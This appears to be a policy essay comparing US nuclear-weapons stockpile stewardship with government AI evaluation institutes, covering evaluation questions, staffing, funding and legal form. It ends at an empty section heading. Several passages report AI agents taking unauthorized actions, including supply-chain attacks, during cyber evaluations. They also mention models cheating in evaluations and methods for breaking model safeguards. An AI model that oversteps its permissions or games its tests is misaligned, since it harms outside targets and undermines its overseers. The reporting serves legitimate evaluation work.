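# Nuclear-weapons supercomputing as a precedent for public evaluation of AI

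## Background: judging weapons without tests and AI models before release

Stockpile stewardship is the US program for keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable without explosive tests. It dates from the early 1990s, when the United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons underground and its weapons laboratories had to judge them by other means, mainly computer simulation. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the weapons, founded the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) for this purpose. Over ten years, ASCI paid for the staff, computers and software, and for showing that the simulations could be trusted.

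Governments now face a similar task with artificial intelligence. Private companies build the most capable AI models, and officials want to know before release whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Since 2023, Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up institutes to find out, but their methods are still unsettled. The weapons program is decades older and has a record that anyone can examine, so it may offer lessons for the public evaluation of AI. The comparison bears on each of a public evaluator's tasks: choosing the question it will answer, hiring staff, obtaining computing power, deciding what counts as proof, getting access to the models, and letting someone else check its work. The lessons may differ from task to task because the government owned the weapons but does not own the models.

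### The end of nuclear testing

The United States carried out more than 1,000 full-scale nuclear tests, at first in the atmosphere and from 1963 only underground. For 47 years, testing was the main way to learn how, and how well, the weapons worked, according to Larzelere's *Delivering Insight* (2009), the fullest history of ASCI. Computers helped from the beginning. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, calculated the expected yield of early hydrogen bomb designs. But the laboratories could keep their simulation programs fairly simple, because a test would show whether the calculation was right. *25 Years of Accomplishments*, the Advanced Simulation and Computing Program's official record of 1995 to 2020, says designers often needed several tests to cover all the conditions a single weapon might meet.

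On October 2, 1992, President George H. W. Bush began a unilateral moratorium on underground nuclear testing. President Clinton extended it the next year and in August 1995 endorsed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The Senate had not ratified the treaty when Larzelere wrote in 2009, but the United States was still following its terms.

Three laboratories that the federal government owns and contractors run still had to vouch for the weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, grew out of the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs, and it designs the nuclear components of weapons. Lawrence Livermore, in California, has done the same kind of work since 1952, competing with Los Alamos and reviewing its designs. Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts, including the firing systems, the radars and the parachutes that slow a falling bomb. Every year the three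 directors must give the president a signed judgment on whether the weapons remain safe and would work as designed.

After 1992 the laboratories had to judge weapons without nuclear tests, the only experiments that showed a whole weapon working. John Immele, a deputy director at Los Alamos, compared the weapons to Ferraris: small, difficult to manufacture, and in some cases with little room between the conditions they must survive and the conditions that would make them fail. The military was going to keep them much longer than their designers had planned. A halt to new designs ruled out replacing them, and factories had changed so much that many spare parts could not be identical to the originals. Until 1992, the laboratories could have tested in the Nevada desert whether a bomb with a remade component or forty-year-old plutonium would still work.

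Vic Reis, who took charge of the Energy Department's weapons programs in August 1993, proposed to replace the tests with a better scientific understanding of the weapons. The stockpile stewardship program that the department launched in 1994 had three parts. New facilities would allow more precise experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A larger surveillance program would check the aging weapons for changes. ASCI would supply simulations detailed enough to replace the information that tests had provided.

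Reis told a workshop in Santa Fe in September 1994 that they had ten years. The weapons were aging, and the laboratories needed scientists who had taken part in real tests to check the new simulations against the old test data. Most of those scientists would soon retire. ASCI's funding started in October 1995, with fiscal year 1996, and its leaders set 2005 as the deadline for a first full-scale simulation capability. That meant computers that could perform 100 trillion operations a second and programs that could model a weapon in three dimensions. ASCI reached the computing target in 2005. By then it had spent more than $5.2 billion, over 80 percent of it on people doing research.

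The work continued as a permanent program, Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that has overseen the weapons laboratories since 2000. The program describes simulation results as now a cornerstone of the annual assessment of each weapon. Bruce Tarter, who directed Livermore when ASCI began, recalled having been "very skeptical" of such a new approach to assessing weapons.

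Both of these accounts come from inside the program. Livermore commissioned Larzelere's history, members of its staff sat on the editorial board, and Larzelere had been one of ASCI's early leaders. Laboratory staff also wrote the 25-year record, and they acknowledge a debt to the earlier book. Larzelere interviewed more than 40 people involved in the program, and some of what they said is frank for an official history. Reis, for example, had orders to shrink the weapons complex but remembered thinking that "the first thing I had to do was to save the Laboratories", and the test ban gave him a reason to do so. ASCI was therefore both a technical program and a way to keep three large institutions running. The book has small slips (it puts the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1992), but readers can check its dates and budget figures elsewhere. Its verdict that ASCI "accomplished all of the major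 goals set at its beginning" needs checking against reviews by people who had no part in the work. It is much harder to establish whether a simulation can replace a nuclear test than to measure a computer's speed, and the program's leaders had strong motives to believe that it could.

### The institutes that test AI models

An AI model is a program whose abilities come from training on large amounts of data. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. Developers do not program those abilities line by line, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 description of the British AI Security Institute's methods, uses the working criterion of whether a system is likely to match or surpass the best existing ones at general-purpose tasks. The institute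 took the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide, and admitted that this could miss other risky systems.

Developers test their own models. Private evaluators, some of them nonprofits, also test models, as have government institutes since 2023. Part of the case for outside testing is that a company has an interest in the result, while an independent evaluator can choose which risks to examine and can check the company's claims. Governments have a further advantage in assessing national security risks, because judging realistically who might misuse a model, and how, often requires classified information.

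Britain set up the first AI safety institute. Its government formed a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and built the AI Safety Institute on it after an international summit at Bletchley Park that November. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the responsible minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, a change that the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference (Silicon Republic, *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*, 2025). The abbreviation UK AISI fits both names. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a register of AI policies, describes the institute as the model for later ones in the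 United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the order applies the new term to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super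 Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated the day after the order, uses the new name throughout.

According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, serves as industry's main point of contact in the government, and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. The center leads a task force on the national-security risks of AI, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. One of them is the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories and so already has a part in testing AI.

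Neither institute can require companies to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to compel them to do so and depends on their goodwill. They still judge it highly effective and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. The weapons laboratories never had to ask for access because they had designed the weapons themselves, but this also meant that the people judging a weapon worked for the institution that had built it.

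### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluator starts with a possible harm and looks for tasks relevant to it. The simplest are sets of questions, for instance on how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Other tasks require the model to act as an agent, using software tools to work through many steps by itself. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find text that the evaluators have hidden in a target computer. Experts may also spend days probing a model by hand. The most laborious method is an uplift study, which measures how much difference the model makes by comparing people who attempt a task with it to people who have only existing tools, such as an internet search.

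A model can do badly on a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator asked in the wrong way. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Evaluators rephrase the instructions, give the model extra training or better tools, and try to get around the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. But a model tuned on the test tasks will look more capable than it is, so UK AISI uses different tasks for elicitation and for the final measurement. In 2024, the institute did not claim that it could get as much out of a model as a determined user might.

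Scoring is easy when a task has a definite end, such as finding the hidden text. For open-ended questions, a human expert marks the answers, or another AI model does so using a marking scheme that experts wrote. The evaluator then compares the score with those of people or earlier models and writes a report. In UK AISI's 2024 scheme, a quick automated round takes one to two weeks including the report, and the deepest examinations take several weeks, compared with the ten years that ASCI had.

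A joint test by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026 shows the kind of results such evaluations produce. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released its model Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once they are public, anyone with enough computing power can run it. The results came out on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part of the test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets toward a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. It never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

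The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack once. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

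The two institutes concluded from the single success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They acknowledged that the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers deliberately included a path to the goal. Their conclusion is much narrower than the statement a weapons laboratory director signs each year. In 2024, UK AISI considered the science too young for an outside evaluator to certify that a model is safe.

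One reason is what an evaluator can observe. An evaluator can run the actual model repeatedly, which no weapons scientist could do with a weapon after 1992. But the evaluator cannot let the model cause large-scale harm to find out whether it can, so they use stand-ins like the simulated network and have to show that these resemble the real thing. The weapons scientists also used stand-ins, but they could compare theirs with records of more than 1,000 nuclear explosions. No comparable archive exists for large-scale harm from AI models.

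## Choosing the question the evaluator must answer

The directors of the weapons laboratories know a year ahead that they will have to say whether each type of weapon is still safe and reliable, and whether anyone needs to explode one to be sure. Nobody has given the AI institutes such a definite question, so they choose among several. Their choice determines what evidence they must collect and whether anyone can act on the result.

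### The annual assessment

President Clinton ordered the yearly judgment when he endorsed the test ban, and Congress later made it law. *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes the standard the laboratory directors apply. The Air Force and the Navy, which would have to use the weapons, write two documents for each one. One lists the performance they require, such as the explosive yield, and the other describes the normal and abnormal conditions the weapon may meet during its life. The directors certify a new weapon against these requirements, and the certification stands until the weapon is retired or the certification is revoked. In the annual assessment, the directors judge whether each type still meets the standard it met at the start, and whether resolving any doubt would take an underground nuclear test.

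The cycle takes about 14 months. Technical staff write a report on each weapon type, drawing on old test data, simulations, new experiments and inspections. At least one weapon of every type is examined at the Pantex Plant in Texas each year, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). More than 1,000 people at Los Alamos contribute to an assessment of about 100 pages, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence*. Each laboratory also has a red team, which includes experts from the other two, to challenge the findings.

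Each director then writes and signs a letter. Laura McGill signed Sandia's 2025 letter on September 22. The head of US Strategic Command, which plans for the use of nuclear weapons, signs a separate letter that also covers military effectiveness. The secretaries of energy and defense must pass all four letters to the president unaltered, with their own conclusions, and the president must forward them to Congress. Another section of the US Code, *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*, forbids anyone, including White House budget and security officials, to punish or restrain a director for giving the president or Congress a professional opinion.

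A director who finds a problem that only a nuclear explosion could resolve must name the specific test needed and explain why nothing else would do. Clinton attached a condition to the test ban for this case: if the two secretaries told the president that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon, the president, in consultation with Congress, would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the decision to test would still fall to the president. Officials told GAO that they would notify the secretaries, the president and Congress of an urgent problem at once, without waiting for the letters.

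The response to a defect depends on how serious it is. When an inspection finds a possible problem with a weapon, the laboratories investigate its cause and extent. If the assessments find a deficiency, the commander's letter must discuss which other weapons or measures could make up for it. The government also records exceptions, where a weapon falls short of a military requirement, and limitations on how the military may deploy or handle it. A later GAO report counted 60 exceptions, half of them about safety, and 30 limitations. Officials said none was serious enough to remove a weapon from the stockpile.

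NNSA (2022) reported that in 25 years of these assessments, the three directors had found the stockpile safe, secure and effective, and further nuclear testing unnecessary. Sound weapons would explain these results, but so would assessors who felt unable to give any other answer. The 90 recorded exceptions and limitations count against the second explanation, because they show that assessors do report unfavorable findings. Still, the United States has conducted no nuclear test since 1992 that could check the directors' answers.

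### Reis's three marks and the ten-year deadline

Vic Reis had framed the task before Clinton made it a yearly duty. At the Santa Fe workshop, Larzelere reports, Reis said a great laboratory meets three conditions: it works on an important national or world problem, it has a real mission that poses a scientific and technical challenge, and it delivers a product, which makes it more than "just a general science laboratory". In the Cold War, the problem was the threat of nuclear war, the mission was to deter it, and the product was the weapons. Reis argued that stewardship still met all three conditions. The laboratories would reduce the nuclear danger by maintaining a stockpile of safe and reliable weapons, and the challenge was to do so without new designs or nuclear tests.

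Reis also chose the problem for its appeal to scientists. In an account published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Reis recalled that the laboratories "really couldn't help themselves because that's what scientists love to do". Scientists at an AI institute are also drawn to interesting questions, which may not be the ones an official needs answered. Insisting on a product guards against this.

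Reis said that if the simulations weren't good enough by the ten-year deadline, the laboratories would need to go back to testing, which would "probably not be an option". According to *The big science of stockpile stewardship*, a Physics Today article that Reis co-wrote in 2016, he and others on the planning team expected stewardship as a whole to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing program.

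The question also determined how much computing was needed. Steve Berggren, the Air Force officer who drew up the first plan for ASCI in July 1994, started from what stewardship would require. Existing models could not make reliable predictions without nuclear tests to validate them, and Berggren concluded that computer memory and speed would have to grow at least a thousandfold by the early 2000s. Because the directors had to vouch for complete weapons, the goal was to simulate a full weapon in three dimensions.

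### Four questions for an AI evaluator

A government could put at least four questions to an AI evaluator. Each calls for its own evidence and informs a different decision.

| Question | Evidence it needs | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model pass a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government says extra action is needed? | Scores on relevant tasks after thorough elicitation, against a level chosen in advance | Whether the developer should add protections or delay release |
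| Does the model give uplift? | An uplift study, comparing people with and without the model | How far to restrict the model, and how much to spend on defenses against its misuse |
| Do its safeguards hold? | The time and skill that expert attackers need to get past them | Whether to release the model with these safeguards, and to whom |
| Does it act against instructions? | Records of what the model does in realistic settings where it has a chance to overstep | How much access and independence to allow it |

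The answers can support different conclusions. A model may pass a threshold and still give little uplift if the same help is available elsewhere. Strong safeguards may be enough for a model that people can use only through its developer's service, but they protect less once the weights are public, because anyone can then retrain the model. In October 2026, UK AISI examined one such safeguard, removing dangerous material from the data used to train protein models. It worked, but retraining could undo it, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of the institute's publications.

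UK AISI, which phrases its research areas as questions, has taken on the widest range. Its questions include "How much can AI systems assist with cyber attacks?", how well safeguards prevent misuse, and how reliably AI systems behave as intended. The cyberattack question is worded in terms of uplift, but much of the institute's published work on it measures what models can do by themselves. The institute has also attacked safeguards directly, and in February 2026 it described an automated method for breaking through those of the best-defended systems.

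The institute's work on disobedient models has grown quickly, partly by accident. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services the target gets from others. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The cyber evaluation was meant to test what models could do but also revealed what they would do without permission, which shows that an evaluator cannot keep the two questions entirely separate.

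CAISSI's mandate is narrower on some points and broader on others. NIST tells the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which mainly raises the questions of capability and uplift. On November 24, 2026, the center released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as draft guidance for public comment. The mandate mentions covert, malicious behavior only in adversaries' systems, though the center has also published research on models that cheat in evaluations. The center must also assess the state of international competition in AI, which concerns economic and strategic position more than safety.

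NNSA leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*, an official summary of its work. The subject is close to the agency's existing expertise, and the question is the most narrowly defined of any the three bodies have taken on.

The institutes meet two of Reis's marks, an important problem and plenty of technical difficulty, but their product is less clear. UK AISI's publications since 2025 include studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how much AI raises office workers' productivity and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. These are reasonable subjects, but the list resembles the output of a general science laboratory. The weapons letters go to named officials who must pass them on, and the law spells out what a director must report if a weapon needs a nuclear test. Few AI evaluations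 lead to any comparable duty. After the joint test of Kimi K3, for example, neither institute could hold back the model's weights. A capability threshold comes closest to the weapons question, provided someone other than the evaluator sets the level and says beforehand what will happen if a model crosses it.

### The argument from precedent

The argument for copying the weapons program is that the government is responsible for the risk from AI and cannot rely on the seller's word. The government met the same need for nuclear weapons by having technical judgment of its own. Since the conditions for AI are similar, the argument goes, it should have that judgment for AI as well.

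Most people would agree that the state is accountable for the risk of attacks on public networks or the use of biological weapons, whoever made the tools. Even an administration that had put rapid innovation first moved in this direction in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the state can be accountable for a risk without running the tests itself. Drug regulators, for example, mostly review trials that manufacturers have paid for. They need enough expertise to judge the evidence and enough authority to demand more.

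Distrust of the seller is also well founded. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says in its proposal *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they have selected. This is an overstatement, since government institutes run their own tests, but they need the company's consent to test unreleased models. Taylor, who set up the American center at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind their abilities, and proposes public, standardized testing tools. Outsiders could use such tools too, so distrust of companies is a reason for independent testing, but not necessarily for testing by the state. The classified information that some tests require is a stronger reason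 to involve the government.

The weapons program offers less support here than it first appears to. It had no commercial seller, but the laboratories judged their own designs. NNSA's instructions tell them not to use the assessments to lobby for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies, which suggests that there is a temptation to do so. The government has in effect relied on the designers' own assessments, while requiring experts from the other laboratories to challenge them and protecting the directors who give them. If that arrangement is acceptable for nuclear weapons, an AI company could argue that its own tests are enough, given similar checks. But AI companies earn money by releasing models, and they have no legal duty like that of the laboratory directors, who must report every shortcoming to the president.

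For nuclear weapons, in-house judgment was plausibly enough, but this is unproven. Presidents have received a detailed technical opinion every year, and the government has managed without nuclear tests. This shows that officials could make decisions on the laboratories' advice, but whether the advice was correct depends on how far the simulations can be trusted.

The argument is weakest where it claims that the same conditions hold for AI. The government owned the weapons, so its staff could take one apart, consult decades of test records and question the people who had worked on it. Red team members may interview laboratory employees without telling management in advance. Unless a model's weights are public, an AI evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show. Ownership also let the government act on a bad result by repairing a weapon, restricting its use or replacing it. With a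 private company's model, the government has to persuade the company or use whatever powers the law provides. Legislation could give evaluators the right to inspect models and let the government order changes to models it does not own. Public judgment is still needed, but AI evaluation requires legal powers that the weapons program never had to seek.

The difference in pace is harder to correct by law. A speaker in *Science-based stockpile stewardship at Los Alamos National Laboratory* called nuclear weapons "a 50-year responsibility, not just a 5-year responsibility". According to Physics Today, when Reis and others planned the program, they assumed that the stockpile would shrink over 20 years but keep similar types of weapon. They could therefore spend a decade simulating weapons that would still be in the stockpile when they finished. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June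 16, 2026, and GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to NIST. At that rate, the company would release about seven models during one 14-month weapons assessment.

Warhead designs were not completely fixed, however. Until December 2024, federal law required changes to the stockpile to "remain consistent with basic design parameters", as the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Stockpile management program* show. Congress then removed that wording and expanded the program to cover modernization and replacement. But any change must still be well understood, and the laboratories must be able to certify it without a nuclear test. No similar rule limits AI companies to changes that experts can judge, and their models may advance faster than anyone can develop tests for them.

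For an AI evaluator, staff, tools and methods that it can apply to the next model are therefore a more lasting investment than a verdict on any particular model, which soon loses its value. Even the methods become outdated. UK AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete by themselves was doubling every few months, so a test that is hard this year may be too easy next year. A ten-year plan like Reis's could still fund the underlying science, but from the start the evaluator would have to deliver useful answers within weeks.

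### Judging AI and building it

The weapons laboratories design weapons as well as judge them, but the case for a government laboratory that builds its own frontier models needs separate evidence. The decisions in the table require someone who can judge a model, not government ownership of a rival model. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, for instance, proposes a contractor-run laboratory, independent of commercial interests, whose core work includes measuring and evaluating models.

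The weapons record gives mixed evidence on whether people can judge well what they no longer build. After 1992, the laboratories assessed the stockpile for years without designing new weapons for it. But they relied on scientists who had designed and tested weapons before, and ASCI's deadline reflected the fear of losing them. The 2024 amendment also requires the program to develop new generations of experts in design and production as well as certification, which suggests that Congress did not think the skill of judging would last by itself.

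AI evaluators likewise need practical experience with the models they judge. They have to retrain models and attack their safeguards, and training smaller models could help them understand how abilities arise. None of this requires building a competitor to the leading companies' products. A government that did build one would also have to assess it, and would need the same protections against a conflict of interest that it needs for the weapons laboratories.

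## Recruiting staff and choosing a legal form

By Larzelere's count, ASCI spent over $400 million a year, more than 80 percent of its budget, on people doing research, although it became famous for its computers. That figure probably covers more than the laboratories' own staff, since hundreds of people in universities and computer companies also worked on the program. The researchers wrote the simulation programs, the tools for running them on thousands of processors at once, and the software that turned the results into pictures a designer could examine. The program also depended on veterans of real nuclear tests, and its name began with "Accelerated" because they were nearing retirement.

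### Knowledge that is hard to write down

If MacKenzie and Spinardi were right in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), good records could not fully replace the veterans. The two University of Edinburgh social scientists distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can (definitions quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge. They argue that if weapons design stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, the ability to build nuclear weapons would partly disappear, and recovering it would be a little like inventing the weapons again.

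Mackenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence is that the first atomic bomb was hard to copy. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, when Los Alamos was about to test it. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it had some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full support, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the wartime project, although several British scientists had worked on the original.

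Neither case shows the effect of design skill alone. The Soviet Union was building a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, and Britain was slow even with people who had first-hand experience. Much of the delay may have come from having to build factories and produce materials. The few scientists who returned to Britain may also have brought home only part of what several thousand people at Los Alamos had known.

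The same research includes interviews more directly relevant to ASCI, in which designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that their simulation programs, some a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgment. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their employers acted as if it were true. According to a press account reposted by the campaign group LASG, Los Alamos created a three-year course for new weapons designers that admitted a dozen people every two years. The laboratory brought back a 67-year-old physicist, who had led its weapons-design group around 1980, to lecture and write one of the textbooks.

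Experienced people were scarce throughout. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers in 1995 at no more than a few dozen. Ten years later Linton Brooks, then head of NNSA, said in an interview for Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus. He added that most of them could "retire tomorrow". ASCI had just reached its deadline, so the planners' estimate of how long they had was about right.

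AI evaluation depends on similar judgment, both in elicitation and in reading the results. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or just tried every possibility. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that others can run the same kinds of test, but a newcomer who can install it in an afternoon may still not know which results to distrust. A new institute should therefore hire a few experienced evaluators first and let recruits work beside them, rather than take on a large group and give them a manual.

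The weapons laboratories had a great advantage in staffing because they already employed nearly everyone with the relevant experience. In AI, companies employ most of the people who have trained a frontier model. Experience with AI also becomes outdated faster. A designer's memory of a 1980s test remained useful because the weapon was still in the stockpile, but experience with a 2024 model is a much poorer guide to one released in 2026. An AI institute therefore has less reason than the laboratories did to offer careers for life, and more reason to keep exchanging people with companies and universities.

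### University centers as a source of recruits

ASCI paid universities to train people in the methods it needed. In July 1997, after a competition that drew about 80 preliminary proposals, the Energy Department chose five research centers and promised each about $4 million to $5 million a year for five years. Each center simulated something as complicated as a weapon but not secret. The subjects were exploding stars (University of Chicago), explosives caught in a fire (Utah), solid-fuel rockets (Illinois), gas turbines (Stanford), and the effect of shock waves on explosive materials (California Institute of Technology). Like a nuclear explosion, these problems involve processes at very different scales of size and time. University researchers could therefore work on the same difficulties as the laboratories, use ASCI's computers, and publish what they found.

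A team from all three laboratories met formally with each center every spring, and a panel of seven people, five of them from outside the national laboratories, reviewed its work every autumn. Dick Watson of Livermore, who helped to plan the centers, said the reviews were crucial because university researchers kept going back to working within their separate departments. Professors and students could not build and maintain such large programs alone, so the centers had to hire full-time scientific and software staff.

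All five universities later created teaching programs in computational simulation, some with their own degrees. Larzelere counts these programs, along with the simulations themselves, as proof of success. The number of graduates who took jobs at the laboratories would better measure how well the centers supplied recruits. Smaller grants did less well. ASCI started 13 projects, each planned to run for three years at $200,000 to $400,000 a year, and cut some of them short when its budget tightened.

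The centers are among the easier parts of the program to copy. Students can learn to evaluate AI on models whose weights are public, and much of the work needs no security clearance. The five centers together cost $20 million to $25 million a year, which is under 5 percent of ASCI's average spending but at least twice CAISI's entire current budget. UK AISI has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. A government that pays for such training should expect to lose many of the graduates to the companies whose models it wants to test, because those companies pay much more.

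### How contractors run the weapons laboratories

Contractors run the weapons laboratories, so the scientists the laboratories compete to hire do not become civil servants. The University of California ran Los Alamos from the war onward and Livermore from its early years, and still ran both during ASCI's first decade. A division of AT&T ran Sandia for many years until 1993, when Martin Marietta, now part of Lockheed Martin, took over. Larzelere describes the arrangement as a compromise between the government's need for secrecy and the habits of university scientists, who expect to share their results. Some staff held joint appointments at the university and a laboratory.

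All three laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal category for organizations that do long-term research neither the government nor ordinary contractors can do as well. An FFRDC does not have to follow the federal pay scale or civil-service hiring rules. Its agreement with the sponsoring agency lasts at most five years but can be renewed, and a new contractor can take over while the staff, buildings and records stay in place, as happened at Sandia. In return, the FFRDC must work in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and open its affairs to its sponsor. It may not bid against private companies for other federal work, and the agreement must state whether it can work for anyone besides the sponsor. The weapons laboratories have done paid research for the Defense Department and, later, the Department of Homeland Security.

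Opinions differ on how closely the sponsor should direct the work. The Federation of American Scientists cites a panel of experts who believed that the best sponsors set the objectives and let the laboratory decide how to meet them. The Energy Department worked roughly this way before ASCI. Under ASCI, headquarters took a much larger part in technical decisions and made the three laboratories plan together, because scientists at each one tended to reject tools from the others. This seems to have worked, at least by the program's own account. But when the department later tightened oversight of its laboratories in general, critics complained of micromanagement. ASCI may have fared better because a few technically capable people at headquarters had a specific goal and a deadline, which is hard to reproduce with general rules. An AI institute that relied on an FFRDC would need similarly capable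 people on its own staff.

### Money, pay and turnover at the AI institutes

Both AI institutes are instead government offices, although UK AISI says it was designed "like a startup in the government". It has more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams, and a budget of £66 million each financial year. Its recruits come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Those who aren't senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some of them called a government "tour of duty".

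Some recruits also have to give up investments. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. Few weapons scientists faced such a choice, because the nuclear stockpile was not open to private investment.

The American center, CAISSI, is far smaller. It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP puts its funding for fiscal year 2026 at $15 million, which is about a sixth of UK AISI's budget. Congress provided up to $10 million for the year, and IFP adds half of a $10 million loan that covered 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for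 improvements to federal agencies' technology. Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, so $10 million is the better guide to the center's continuing income.

More money may come. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP notes that NIST could also move money from its main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, some 70 percent of it flexible. The extra $16 million would be about 2 percent of the flexible part. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI.

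The American center is small partly because it has an eighth of UK AISI's funding, too little to employ as many people even if enough applied. Its pay probably also attracts fewer applicants. The top of the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal professionals, was $195,200 in Washington in 2025, almost exactly the British limit, but salaries outside government are generally higher in the United States.

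The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 it hired a director, but the administration fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In November the head of NIST was still acting director. Other staff have left too, and in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

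UK AISI's leadership changed in the same year, but with less disruption. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute kept its funding when Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister during this period. Both institutes are ordinary parts of a government department, so legal form alone cannot explain the difference between them.

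### A staffing budget of $26 million

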